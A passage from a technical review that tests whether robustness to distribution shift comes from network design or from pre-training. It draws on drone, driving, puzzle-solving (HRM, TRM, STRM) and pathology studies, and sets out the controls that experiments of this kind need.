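
In a later study by part of the same group, *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, Quach, Chahine and colleagues (2024) trained drones entirely in simulation. They took 430 phone pictures of an indoor flight room and used Gaussian splatting, which fits millions of small, soft-edged blobs of colour to the pictures so that the room can be shown from any angle. The drone had to approach a coloured target, stop, and turn left for red or right for blue.

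In 40 real flights in the same room, the best liquid network (a CfC) succeeded 75% of the time and the LSTM 12.5%. On a campus lawn, the CfC succeeded 50% of the time and the LSTM never did. The liquid part had 12,300 adjustable parameters and the LSTM had 308,000, so greater size can't explain the liquid network's higher success rate.

The best liquid network had one advantage in its training data, because its images came at irregular intervals while the LSTM's came at a steady three per second. A second liquid network, trained at the same steady rate, is a fairer comparison. In the simulated room, this network and the LSTM performed similarly, handling the first target 79% and 72% of the time. In the real room, the liquid network's rate fell to 55% and the LSTM's to 12.5%. This is good evidence that the liquid design helped with the move from simulation to reality, at least for the networks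 the team chose to fly.

The results of retraining are less reassuring. Quach and colleagues trained the liquid network five times and did the same for an LSTM that received the time since the last image as an extra input. They tested all ten networks on a course of 100 targets, this time in a simulator with plain, unrealistic graphics. The table gives the average number of targets each network reached before failing, ordered from best to worst within each design.

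| Network | Best run | Second | Middle | Fourth | Worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid network | 94.4 | 94.2 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 41.1 |
| LSTM with timing | 9.9 | 9.8 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 6.0 |

Quach and colleagues take the averages as a sign that the liquid architecture is better. But the median run scored 7.2 for the liquid network and 6.2 for the LSTM, so the whole difference in averages comes from two excellent runs. If the architecture made no difference, two excellent runs among ten would both be from liquid networks 22% of the time. The design may well make excellent results possible, but a developer can't count on one from a single training run. On an easier test with one target, the LSTM did slightly better on average over five runs, at 95% against 89%.

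The choice of training flights mattered about as much as the choice of network. When the researchers kept the liquid network but started the training flights with the target nearer the centre of the image, the average fell from 41.1 targets to 5.1. The network had not learned to recover when the target was at the edge of its view, because its training flights never showed the target there.

The team also trained all four networks on the plain graphics and tested them in the photorealistic room, where none handled the first target more than 23% of the time. They concluded that realistic training images are crucial, which is evidence that training data matters for robustness.

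### Is the robustness exclusive to liquid networks?

Chahine and colleagues state in their abstract that this level of robustness is "exclusive to liquid networks". Their experiment can't support that, because it compared only six small sequence models, which all learned visual features from the same few drone flights. None used vision pre-trained on large datasets. The researchers say they left out large models because a drone's onboard computer can't run them fast enough. The results do support the narrower claim that a liquid network was the most robust of the six on this task, though more clearly for the CfC than for the NCP.

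Other groups have compared liquid networks with standard ones on different tasks, with mixed results. In *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition*, Thu, Oo and Supnithi (2026) tested a liquid network, the CfC, and an LSTM with part of the input removed at test time. On handwritten digits recorded by a motion-sensitive camera, accuracy with 30% of the frames missing fell to 77.5% for the LSTM but only to 91.8% for the CfC. On sketches recorded stroke by stroke, the LSTM was more accurate with 30% missing (74.3% against 68.8%), and the CfC was more accurate with 70% missing (22.5% against 18.4%).

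In a hospital test for sepsis, the larger CfC raised 2 false alarms and the LSTM raised 151. Thu and colleagues consider the CfC the better candidate for clinical use, but it caught only 10% of the cases, compared with 22% for the LSTM. It may have raised fewer false alarms only because it raised fewer alarms overall. Thu and colleagues also trained each network only once, which is a serious limitation given the experience with the drones.

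*Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (Zong, Bierly and colleagues, 2025), a review, repeats the claim about flight robustness based on the 2023 flights. It also reports small experiments of its own. An LSTM had a slightly lower error than a liquid network in predicting the movements of a simulated walking robot, and a CfC beat another standard recurrent network by 10 to 11% in predicting intensive-care patients' condition five steps ahead. Neither task involves a camera moving into new scenery, so these experiments neither confirm nor refute the drone result.

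### Pre-trained vision on the same kind of drone

Some of the same researchers later tried pre-trained vision. *Flex* (Chahine, Quach and colleagues, 2024) uses a frozen BLIP-2, a model pre-trained on images and text from the web. The system divides the camera image into as many as 256 patches and computes features for each patch together with a typed instruction such as "Fly to the red ball". A small policy network then turns the features into flight commands. The training data were 300 simulated flights towards a red or a blue ball, all in one scene.

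With a transformer as the policy, Flex succeeded in at least 90% of simulated flights in most tests, including tests in a second, very different scene and with objects it had never flown to, such as a horse and a watermelon. It fell below 90% only in the new scene, where it confused purple targets with purple walls. On a real campus lawn, it flew to a cardboard man in a wig, among other targets, with "no notable failures". The researchers don't report the number of flights, so we can't calculate a confidence interval for that result.

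Flex learned from plain simulator graphics. All four of Quach's networks learned to see only from the same kind of images, and they failed in a photorealistic room. The tasks differ, since Flex didn't have to choose a direction to turn, but the contrast is still the best sign in the drone work that broad pre-training can help a controller handle a visual change that a compact design could not.

But pre-training didn't remove bias in the task data. After training only on flights to a red ball, the drone flew to the red ball even when the instruction named the blue one. Adding blue-ball flights to the training data fixed this. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found the same pattern in image classifiers.

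Performance evidently depended on the policy network as well as the features. A convolutional policy on the same frozen features also did well, though the transformer beat it by 10% or more. A simpler policy, which averaged the features before using them, failed almost completely in the new scene on every task except the one it had trained on.

### Driving with up to three changes at once

Mallak and Maalouf (2026) made a more systematic comparison for cars in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*. (Maalouf also worked on Flex, so the two studies aren't fully independent.) They used a simulator built from real driving recordings and described each environment by five factors: rural or urban scene, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They trained their main policies on 14 recordings of rural driving on dry summer days with cars, then tested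 them with one, two or three factors changed at a time. An episode counted as a success if it lasted 200 simulator steps, just under seven seconds, without ending early for a reason such as the car leaving the road.

| Policy | Pre-trained features | Average success in changed environments | Success with three changes | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | None | 36.9% | – | – |
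| Convolutional | None | 40.4% | 39.2% | about 7 ms |
| Transformer | None | 57.2% | 49.4% | 17 ms |
| Transformer | DINO | 84.0% | 85.3% | about 40 ms |
| Transformer | CLIP | 86.4% | 89.2% | about 67 ms |
| Transformer | BLIP-2 | 88.5% | 89.8% | 2,355 ms |

Replacing the convolutional policy with a transformer added 16.8 points without any pre-training, more than the usual gap between matched image classifiers. However, all the policies used the same training settings, which may have suited the transformer better. Adding pre-trained features to the transformer gave another 27 to 31 points.

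The table has no convolutional policy with pre-trained features, so we can't tell whether the transformer would keep its lead with good features, or whether the two benefits depend on each other. Flex partly fills this gap. Its convolutional policy did well on frozen features but stayed behind the transformer, though this was on a drone and with an unusual convolutional design that processes each patch separately until the last layer. The pre-trained versions also add a large network, and testing that network with random weights would have shown how much the pre-training itself contributed. Neither study included a liquid network.

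Memory alone did not make the driving policies robust either. A transformer that received 16 frames averaged 49.2%, eight points worse than the single-frame version. A convolutional network with a recurrent part reached 47.0%, compared with 40.4% without one. Both of these policies succeeded only about 60% of the time even in the training environment, so they may just have been poorly trained.

The average of 88.5% also hides a much lower result: the BLIP-2 policy succeeded in only 60.6% of episodes when the sole change was from rural to urban scenes. Adding rural night driving to its training data raised this to 70.1%. Across the policies, changing from rural to urban scenes or from day to night cut success by about 31%, while rain cut it by about 7%. The number of changes is a crude guide to difficulty, since changing to a city at night cut success by 28.6%, slightly less than either change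 alone, perhaps because street lighting makes the road easier to see.

Mallak and Maalouf report a headline gain of 11.8 points from increasing the training recordings from 5 to 14, but the season changed too. The 5-recording policy learned from spring driving and averaged 45.4%, while the 14-recording policy learned from summer driving and averaged 57.2%. A summer policy with 5 recordings averaged 52.4%, so the extra recordings added 4.8 points and the change of season added the other 7. The content of the recordings mattered at least as much as their number, since a policy trained on a single autumn recording scored 51.5%, better than the one trained on five spring recordings.

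### Speed and small onboard computers

The most accurate driving policy needed 2.4 seconds for each decision. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 33 metres in that time. The simulator runs at 30 frames a second and evidently paused for each decision, so the 88.5% result doesn't measure how well the policy would drive on a real road, where it would have to react in time.

The trade-off looks much better with the other pre-trained models. DINO added 27 points, compared with BLIP-2's 31, in less than 2% of the time. The car moves about half a metre in the 40 milliseconds each decision takes. But the researchers used a cluster of data-centre GPUs, and a vehicle's own computer would probably be slower.

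The limit is more severe on a drone. All three drone studies used an NVIDIA Jetson TX2 as the onboard computer. Quach and colleagues' networks ran on it at about 2.6 decisions a second, including the time to capture and transfer images. Flex needed more than 10 seconds per image, so the drone sent its images over Wi-Fi to a laptop with a powerful graphics card, which returned just over one command a second. That works on a campus lawn, but not for a drone that flies out of range or has to keep going when the connection drops. Using 64 patches instead of 256 kept success close to 90% in simulation, but if the computing time falls in proportion, the onboard computer would still need over two seconds per image.

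For hardware like this, a compact network may be the only option, and the CfC has the strongest support among the compact networks in these flight tests. A developer who chooses one should train it several times and test every copy, because Quach's five copies differed widely. Pre-training might not help a network this small. Muralidharan and colleagues found that the benefit became unreliable below about 100,000 parameters. Quach's liquid network has about 116,000, including its image layers, while Flex's frozen model has about 10,000 times as many.

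## How should a claim that robustness comes from design be tested?

Outside tests can largely confirm a network's performance and still undermine the explanation for it. This happened with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small puzzle-solving network from 2025. Its designers credited a structure inspired by the brain, but within four months other researchers had come close to its scores or beaten them without most of that structure. The puzzles don't measure robustness to shifted data, but the same checks apply to claims that robustness comes from design.

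### A slow module and a fast one

Brain regions work at different speeds, with slower regions guiding faster ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, copied this with two connected recurrent modules. The fast module handles detailed computation and updates at every step, while the slow module, meant for abstract planning, updates only after the fast one has run for several steps. Wang and colleagues argued that ordinary recurrent networks settle too early, so further steps change almost nothing. In their model, each update of the slow module gives the fast module a new starting point, so the computation continues.

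An outer loop runs the whole network, including both modules, up to 16 times on the same puzzle. Each run after the first starts from the final state of the previous one, and training corrects the network's answer after every run.

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows two or three examples of a hidden rule, which the solver has to apply to a new grid. HRM, which has 27 million parameters and no pre-training, scored 40.3%, while OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5%.

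### What ARC Prize found

ARC Prize, the foundation behind these puzzles, then tested HRM on tasks that aren't available online. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on 120 tasks from the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize called the 32% impressive for such a small model, and said that a model overfitted to the public tasks might have scored 10% or less. With 100 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for the 32% score runs from about 24% to 42%, so the drop from the public score could be partly due to chance.

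The foundation also changed one part of HRM at a time to see what mattered:

- Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size cost about five points, although nobody had tuned the transformer. HRM also used more compute, which may explain part of the gap.
- Allowing one extra run of the outer loop added 13 points, and allowing eight runs instead of one doubled the score. The loop mattered mostly during training. A model trained with up to 16 runs did over 15 points better than one trained without the loop, even when both answered in a single run.
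- HRM had trained on the worked examples from the 400 evaluation tasks, plus 560 other tasks. Without the other 560, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% before.

Training HRM on the evaluation tasks' examples was fair, because the answers to the test grids stayed hidden, but it limits what we can conclude from the score. HRM receives only a grid and an identification number for the task, so it has to learn each task's rule during training and can't attempt a task whose number is new to it.

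### Tiny recursive models

Later studies simplified HRM and improved its scores. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced the two modules with one two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM keeps two states, which she describes as a draft answer and the reasoning behind it. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, merged the two states into one and called the model STRM. The table shows scores on the public evaluation tasks.

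| Model | Structure | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | Two networks, two states | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | One network, two states | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| STRM | One network, one state | 50.0% | 8.3% |

On very hard Sudokus, TRM scored 87.4% and HRM 55.0%. Giving TRM separate networks for its two roles, as in HRM, lowered its score to 82.4%.

Wang and colleagues may still have been right that a mix of fast and slow changes helps. In STRM, some numbers in the state change quickly and others slowly, and the network uses only the slow ones to produce its answer. STRM averaged 91.2% on the Sudokus at the end of training, but only 81.9% when every number changed at the same speed. The mix helped without a separate planning module, and Glass and colleagues think it did so by limiting overfitting.

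Repeated computation helps more on some puzzles than on others. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a public copy of TRM scored 38.25% after one recursion step and 40.50% after the last. Combining the model's answers to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle mattered more, adding 10.75 points. With the wrong task number, the model scored zero. On Sudoku, by contrast, running STRM four times longer than usual raised its average from 91.2% to 96.7%.

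### New tasks and shifted data

ARC measures how well a system learns new tasks, not how well it copes with shifted data. When a tumour detector is used at a new hospital, the images change but the task is still to find tumours. In ARC, the rule changes with every task, and the solver sees examples of the new rule. HRM's ARC results therefore provide little evidence about whether brain-inspired networks handle shifted data well.

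General models now do far better on these puzzles than any of the small networks. ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. The best commercial model it had verified a year earlier scored 37.6%. A developer who only wants the puzzles solved should use a general model. But these models differ from STRM in size, data, training and computation at test time, so we can't tell from the gap which difference matters. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 87.22% for a system built on an open language model and credits many complementary choices, not any single component.

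### Predict where the design should help

A fair test of a robust design requires a written list, made before any training, of the shifts the design should help with and those it should not. For example, the tumour detector by Siddique and colleagues compares each colour reading with the average of its own image. That should help when a laboratory changes its dye, but not when a scanner blurs the slide. If the detector improved equally on both, better general accuracy or better training would be a more likely explanation than the design.

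The list has to come first because some gains will appear by luck. Suppose a tester tries 20 unrelated shifts on which the design makes no difference, and each has a 5% chance of producing a false success. The probability of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Another test is whether the network behaves as the theory behind its design predicts. HRM's training method assumes that the network stops changing its answer once it has found the right one. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, checked this by giving HRM almost completed Sudokus, which are much easier than those it had trained on. It stayed stable only about 75% of the time, and it sometimes failed on a puzzle with a single empty cell. Adding easier puzzles to the training data fixed the problem without any change to the architecture, and also raised accuracy on the hard puzzles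 from 54.5% to 59.9%.

### Cross the design with pre-training

Comparing a new design with a pre-trained ordinary network changes both the design and the pre-training. To separate their effects, the tester can run a two-by-two experiment, training each network with and without the same pre-training. The table below shows invented accuracies at a hospital that was not in the training data. The rows for no pre-training and for one million images make up the two-by-two experiment, and the last row repeats the comparison with far more pre-training data.

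| Pre-training (invented numbers) | Ordinary network | Purpose-built design | Benefit of the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 72% | +10 points |
| 1 million images | 76% | 80% | +4 points |
| 100 million images | 88% | 88% | 0 points |

Three quantities summarise the two-by-two:

- The main effect of design is its average benefit, (10 + 4)/2 = 7 points.
- The main effect of pre-training is its average benefit, (14 + 8)/2 = 11 points.
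- The interaction is the change in the design's benefit when pre-training is added, 4 − 10 = −6 points.

The pre-trained network with the design scores 80%. If the two benefits added up, the interaction would be zero and it would score 86%. The design partly replaces data here, and it adds nothing with 100 million images. A paper that tested only networks trained from scratch would correctly report a ten-point gain, but a developer with a large pre-trained model would get none of it. The design might still be useful on a chip too small for such a model, or for a kind of image that no large dataset covers. If the benefit had stayed at ten points in every row, the design would be supplying something that broad data didn't.

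Benefits also tend to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, because there is less room to improve. The tester can check for this by converting the scores to the probit scale. In this example, the benefits become 0.28, 0.14 and 0, so the decline is not just a ceiling effect.

An interaction is harder to measure than a main effect. Suppose each combination has five training runs, and runs of the same combination typically differ from their average by three points. The design's main effect of 7 points then has a margin of error of 2.8, while the interaction of −6 points has a margin of 5.7, so the tester can only just rule out an interaction of zero. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the main effect would take four times as many runs.

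Many published comparisons leave out one of the four combinations. For example, Mallak and Maalouf did not test a convolutional driving policy with pre-trained features. Habibi and colleagues tested all four with their oscillator network and found an interaction in the opposite direction, with pre-training helping the oscillators under attack but not the ResNet-50.

### Match the conditions and use a strong baseline

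The networks in each row also need the same task data, augmentation, compute and tuning effort, because a difference in any of these can produce a gain that looks like an effect of the design.

Differences in training data can produce large gaps in accuracy. The Recursive Stem Model, a relative of TRM, has a published Sudoku score of 97.5%, achieved with 3.8 million training puzzles and extra computation at test time. When Glass and colleagues trained it on the 1,000 puzzles that HRM and TRM use, its best average was 20.5%.

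Augmentation can be just as misleading. TRM's published score on a set of difficult mazes was 85.3%. Its training code flipped and rotated each maze together with its solution, but a maze can have several equally short paths, and the transformed solution was not always the one the test counted as correct. After Glass and colleagues corrected this, TRM scored 94.5%. Their own STRM scored 94.2%, so comparing it with the published figure would have made it look almost nine points better than TRM when the two were about equal.

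Compute is harder to match than parameter count, because a recursive network uses the same parameters many times. ARC Prize's transformer had as many parameters as HRM but did less computation. A tester who can't match both should run the baseline at two sizes, one with equal parameters and one with equal compute.

Each network should get the same number of tuning trials over a sensible range of settings. The chosen settings can differ, because a learning rate that suits one network may hurt the other. Glass and colleagues searched thoroughly for good TRM settings and also tried STRM's higher learning rate on TRM, but that didn't help.

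The baseline should be the best ordinary method available, not just the one earlier papers used. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, about the same as TRM. Comparing TRM only with large language models would not have shown that a more conventional small network could do as well. For image classifiers, the equivalent baseline is a well-tuned network with weight averaging and the best pre-trained weights that the rules allow.

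### Keep the test data out of training and selection

Developers usually save several versions of a network, called checkpoints, during training, and choosing among them by their test scores inflates the result. On the Sudokus, TRM averaged 88.3% at its best checkpoint and 77.3% at the end of training, while STRM averaged 92.1% and 91.2%. STRM therefore leads by 3.8 points at the best checkpoints and by 13.9 at the end of training. Glass and colleagues report both sets of scores and note that the best-checkpoint scores are slightly biased, because they used some of the test puzzles to choose the checkpoints.

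When testing under distribution shift, developers should follow DomainBed's rule and choose settings for both the baseline and the new design without using the test domain.

Pre-training data can also contain the test data, or data very similar to it. In a two-by-two experiment, this inflates the main effect of pre-training. It can also hide the benefit of a useful design, because an ordinary network pre-trained on the test images leaves little room for improvement. The tester should remove near-duplicates from the pre-training data and, if the claim concerns a new style, everything in that style. When the pre-training data are secret, the best option is to collect new test data and keep them private, though this protection weakens as the test is used. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns that its hidden tasks carry some risk because the foundation has exposed them to commercial models through the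 models' online interfaces.

### Remove the mechanism, then vary its strength

If a design works for the stated reason, removing the mechanism should remove most of the benefit. The tester should replace the mechanism with something of similar size, as ARC Prize did when it substituted a transformer, because deleting a part also makes the network smaller.

An ablation can still make a part look more necessary than it is. When Jolicoeur-Martineau reduced TRM to one state, its Sudoku score fell from 87.4% to 71.9%, and she concluded that the network needed both. STRM, which has only one state, later did better than TRM because its slow numbers replaced the second state. Her ablation showed that TRM does worse without a second state, which doesn't mean that every good network needs one.

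Varying the strength of a mechanism gives more information than switching it off. The slowest numbers in STRM normally respond over about 49 steps. With that time set to 13 steps, the network scored 87.1%; at 75 it scored 90.0%, and at 100 it scored 89.9%. The benefit seems to grow and then level off, although Glass and colleagues trained only one network at each of these settings. By contrast, when ARC Prize varied the number of steps in HRM's hierarchy, both more and fewer steps than the standard setting lowered the score. If a mechanism makes a network robust, strengthening it should also help most where the shift is most severe, and the tester can check this.

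Testing a worst-case claim requires an attack designed for the specific defence (Athalye et al., 2018; Carlini et al., 2019). A standard attack may fail because of gradient masking rather than because the model is robust, so the tester needs to know how the defence works.

### Repeat over seeds, sites and laboratories

Two TRM networks that differed only in their random seed scored 70.0% and 84.6% on the Sudokus after training. Comparing designs by a single training run of each could therefore easily rank them in the wrong order, as the retrained drone controllers also showed. Tests of a new design should include several runs and report how much the results vary.

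The number of sites matters too. Suppose a design changes accuracy at four unseen hospitals by +6, +1, +4 and −1 points (invented numbers). The average gain is 2.5 points. With k sites, a 95% interval for the gain at hospitals of this kind is

average ± t · s/√k

where s is the standard deviation of the gains (3.1 here) and t is 3.18 for four sites. The interval runs from −2.4 to 7.4, so the design might not help at a typical hospital at all. If each hospital supplied 10,000 patches and the tester treated all 40,000 as independent, the margin of error would be only about half a point. That would describe these four hospitals well, but a developer wants to know about the next one.

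Finally, someone other than the designers should repeat the experiment, preferably at a new site and with their own tuning of the baseline. This need not cost much. ARC Prize's run of HRM on the 100 hidden tasks took about nine hours and cost $148.50. ARC Prize could do this because Wang and colleagues had published their code and answered questions about it.

### Are matched tests unfair to young designs?

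A matched test could reject a new design because nobody has yet found the right way to train it. Thousands of people have spent years tuning ordinary transformers and convolutional networks, which also suit existing software and hardware, while a new design may have had a few months of work by one team. The one-state recursive network, for example, looked like a failure in 2025 but beat the two-state version a year later, after Glass and colleagues found a better way to update the state.

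Requiring a design to match a large baseline in size can also penalise it for having a small training set. Doubling the number of layers in TRM, with fewer recursions to keep the compute about equal, lowered its Sudoku score from 87.4% to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that there was too little data for a larger network.

These are good reasons to interpret a failed test cautiously, but they don't justify dropping the controls. Without controls, the comparison is often biased in favor of the new design, because designers spend more effort on their own network than on the baseline, as Siddique and colleagues did. In ARC Prize's test, the ordinary transformer had no tuning and still came within about five points of HRM.

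A tester can make allowances for a new design without favouring it. Its designers should be allowed to choose the optimiser and settings, using the same number of tuning trials as the baseline. If the design can't yet be scaled up, the comparison should use several small sizes and datasets at which both networks train properly, and the claim should cover only that range. The tester can also plot each network's best validation score against the number of tuning trials. If the baseline's curve has levelled off but the new design's is still rising when the trials run out, more tuning might change the result. If both have levelled off and the new design is behind, the case for giving it more time is much weaker.

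## Do benchmark gains carry over to deployment?

A robustness benchmark tests models on a few shifts that its designers chose in advance. In deployment, shifts occur together and keep changing, as when a hospital replaces a scanner, switches to another dye or starts to see different patients. PLISM, a public set of tissue images, covers 91 combinations of just two factors, with 13 staining methods and seven scanners. Shifts also differ in how much they reduce performance. In Mallak and Maalouf's driving simulator, moving from country to city cut success more than four times as much as rain did. An average over a benchmark's shifts is therefore a poor guide to performance in a deployment with a different mix of shifts.

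WILDS is closer to real use than most benchmarks, but its datasets aren't a random sample of deployments either. Koh and colleagues left out shifts that did little harm, and required each shift they kept to matter in a real application and be one a better method could plausibly handle. The shifts they left out include recognising objects from a car in new places and judging the sentiment of reviews from new users and later years. They also warn that robustness may not transfer between benchmarks, citing a method that made models more robust on a standard image dataset but consistently less robust on satellite images.

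### Equal test scores, different behaviour in use

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe underspecification as a further obstacle in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out reference data but behave differently elsewhere. Arbitrary choices, such as the random starting weights, then determine which of these models the developer gets.

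Underspecification is a different problem from biased training data. If chest tubes reveal the diagnosis in the training X-rays, every copy of a model will tend to learn that shortcut and fail in much the same way. With underspecification, some copies may work well at a new hospital and others badly, even though they score about the same on the usual test.

To measure the effect, D'Amour and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned a larger network, BiT, 30 times from the same weights, pre-trained on 300 million images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

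| Test | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Strong pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Strong loss of contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Strong brightening | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the scores follow a bell curve, 95% of the ResNet-50 copies score between 75.7% and 76.1% on ImageNet, but between about 15% and 24% on pixelated images. A copy's ImageNet score had no clear relation to its score on damaged images, so choosing the copy with the best ImageNet score wouldn't help there. Pre-training made the larger network much more accurate on every test, but its copies still varied, and on low-contrast images they varied more than the ResNet-50s did.

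On ObjectNet, the one natural shift in the table, the copies had similar average accuracy, so underspecification doesn't always produce large differences in accuracy. But the copies made different mistakes. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 51% of ObjectNet images on average, compared with 24.5% of ImageNet images from the same classes. Some of that increase is unavoidable when both copies are usually wrong.

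D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in a detector of diabetic eye disease. They fine-tuned ten copies and tested them on 287 images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. AUC varied more between copies on these images than on the ordinary test, and the smaller number of images doesn't fully explain the difference. Two copies gave about equally reliable probabilities on the four familiar cameras, but their reliability differed visibly on the new one. The test was small and covered only one new camera, so it can't show how common the problem is in clinics. But it means that a published score for a design may not hold for the copy a hospital installs, and that retraining a model for an update can change its robustness without changing its ordinary test score.

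### ImageNet progress on real-world datasets

Developers often pick a network because it does well on ImageNet. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested whether networks that do better on ImageNet also do better on real-world datasets. They took 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% and fine-tuned each on six datasets collected for a practical purpose rather than from the web. They tuned every network extensively. The table covers the networks above 70% on ImageNet, with scores for every dataset on a scale from 0 to 100.

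| Task | Gain for 10 more points on ImageNet | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | 2.9 points | 0.26 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 1.1 points | 0.17 |
| Melanoma | 0.5 points | 0.44 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.2 points | 0.12 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.1 points | 0.06 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.0 points | 0.05 |

On four of the six tasks, networks that scored higher on ImageNet did almost no better. For satellite images there was little left to gain, because every network above 60% on ImageNet already scored over 98.5%. For eye disease there was more room to improve. The winning entry in a public competition scored 0.936, where 1 is perfect agreement with the clinicians. A ResNet-50 with larger images, extra data and more augmentation reached 0.896, and the deeper ResNet-152 with the same changes reached 0.890. Stronger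 colour and geometric augmentation alone could add about 0.03, so how the network was trained mattered more than which network was used.

The trend was much stronger when Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt included the weakest networks, so early progress on ImageNet carried over but later gains mostly didn't. The study measures something slightly different from robustness, because each network was trained and tested on the same kind of data. Even the camera-trap test used locations that were in the training data. The study shows that a better ImageNet network is often no better as a starting point for practical work, but it doesn't test how the fine-tuned networks would perform under a further shift.

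When the researchers kept the architecture fixed and replaced ImageNet pre-training with CLIP's, which uses broader data, accuracy improved for camera traps, proteins and cassava leaves but not consistently for the other tasks. They suggest that a large enough model trained on enough web data will do well on any test that also comes from the web. Earlier researchers had found that ImageNet gains transferred reliably to 12 other datasets, all of which came from the web. Even a very large web dataset may not cover eye scans or microscope slides well.

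### Pathology models and the hospital's signature

One remedy is to pre-train models on images from the field where they will be used. This has gone furthest in pathology, where models have been pre-trained on up to 3.1 million slides. If a large amount of data from the right field were enough, these models should represent tumours in much the same way whichever hospital prepared the slide.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of them on 2,000 image patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar features. Their robustness index is

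number of neighbours with the same cancer type ÷ number of neighbours from the same centre

added up over all patches. Above 1, the cancer type shapes the features more than the centre does. Only one model, Virchow2, passed that mark, at 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h both scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and its successor Phikon-v2 0.74. A simple classifier could name the centre from Phikon-v2's features with 99.3% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 83%.

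The centre's signature also contributed to wrong diagnoses. De Jong and colleagues took patches that a nearest-neighbour classifier had misclassified and checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. If the centre made no difference, 20% would have come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

PathoROB, a larger benchmark by Kömen and colleagues, covers 28 biological classes from 34 centres and uses a different formula:

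RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours that share a patch's class but not its centre, and OS is the number that share its centre but not its class. PathoROB's index runs from 0 to 1. In an invented example, 15 of a patch's 50 neighbours share both its cancer type and its centre, 12 share only the type (SO), 18 share only the centre (OS) and 5 share neither. De Jong's index divides the 27 neighbours that share the type by the 33 that share the centre, which gives 0.82. PathoROB's divides the 12 that share only the type by the 30 that share only the type or only the centre, which gives 0.40.

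When computed on the same neighbours, de Jong's index exceeds 1 exactly when PathoROB's exceeds 0.5, so the two indices always match on which influence is stronger. But UNI2-h scores 0.93 on de Jong's index, which is below 1, and 0.757 on PathoROB's, which is above 0.5. This contradiction must come from the choice of images or neighbours, so neither score is a fixed property of the model.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the 20 models in PathoROB had robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877. Robustness correlated with training set size (0.692), which is some support for broad pre-training. But the models also differ in size and training method, and the pattern has exceptions. Phikon-v2 was trained on 460 million image tiles and Phikon on 40 million, yet Phikon-v2 had the lower robustness index in de Jong's test. Correcting the colours and then adjusting the features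 for each centre did not remove the drops in performance between centres.

A high index doesn't guarantee accurate grading. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on prostate cancer grades, training a simple classifier on eight slides and testing it on a ninth. Virchow2, the model with the best index in de Jong's study, got 47.2% right, close to the bottom. HistoEncoder, which had trained only on prostate tissue, came first with 59.7%, although the slide of origin was easiest to identify from its features. These results illustrate that a model can encode less irrelevant information than another and still grade less accurately. The study used only nine slides, all from one hospital, so it didn't test the effect of differences between centres.

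### Training against stain and scanner differences

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) introduces SPECTRA, a training method designed to make broadly pre-trained models more robust to differences in stain and scanner. It uses PLISM, a dataset that shows the same spot of tissue under all 91 combinations of stain and scanner. The network receives a tile under one combination and has to find the same spot among 900 candidates that all share another combination. Colour and sharpness can't identify the right candidate, so the network has to use the tissue itself. Training changes only small added components, which have less than 5% as many parameters as the original network.

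The PathoROB index rose for all seven models, and most ended near 0.9. Phikon-v2 gained the most, from 0.470 to 0.836, and Virchow2 gained the least, from 0.861 to 0.909. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers used PathoROB to decide which version of each model to keep.

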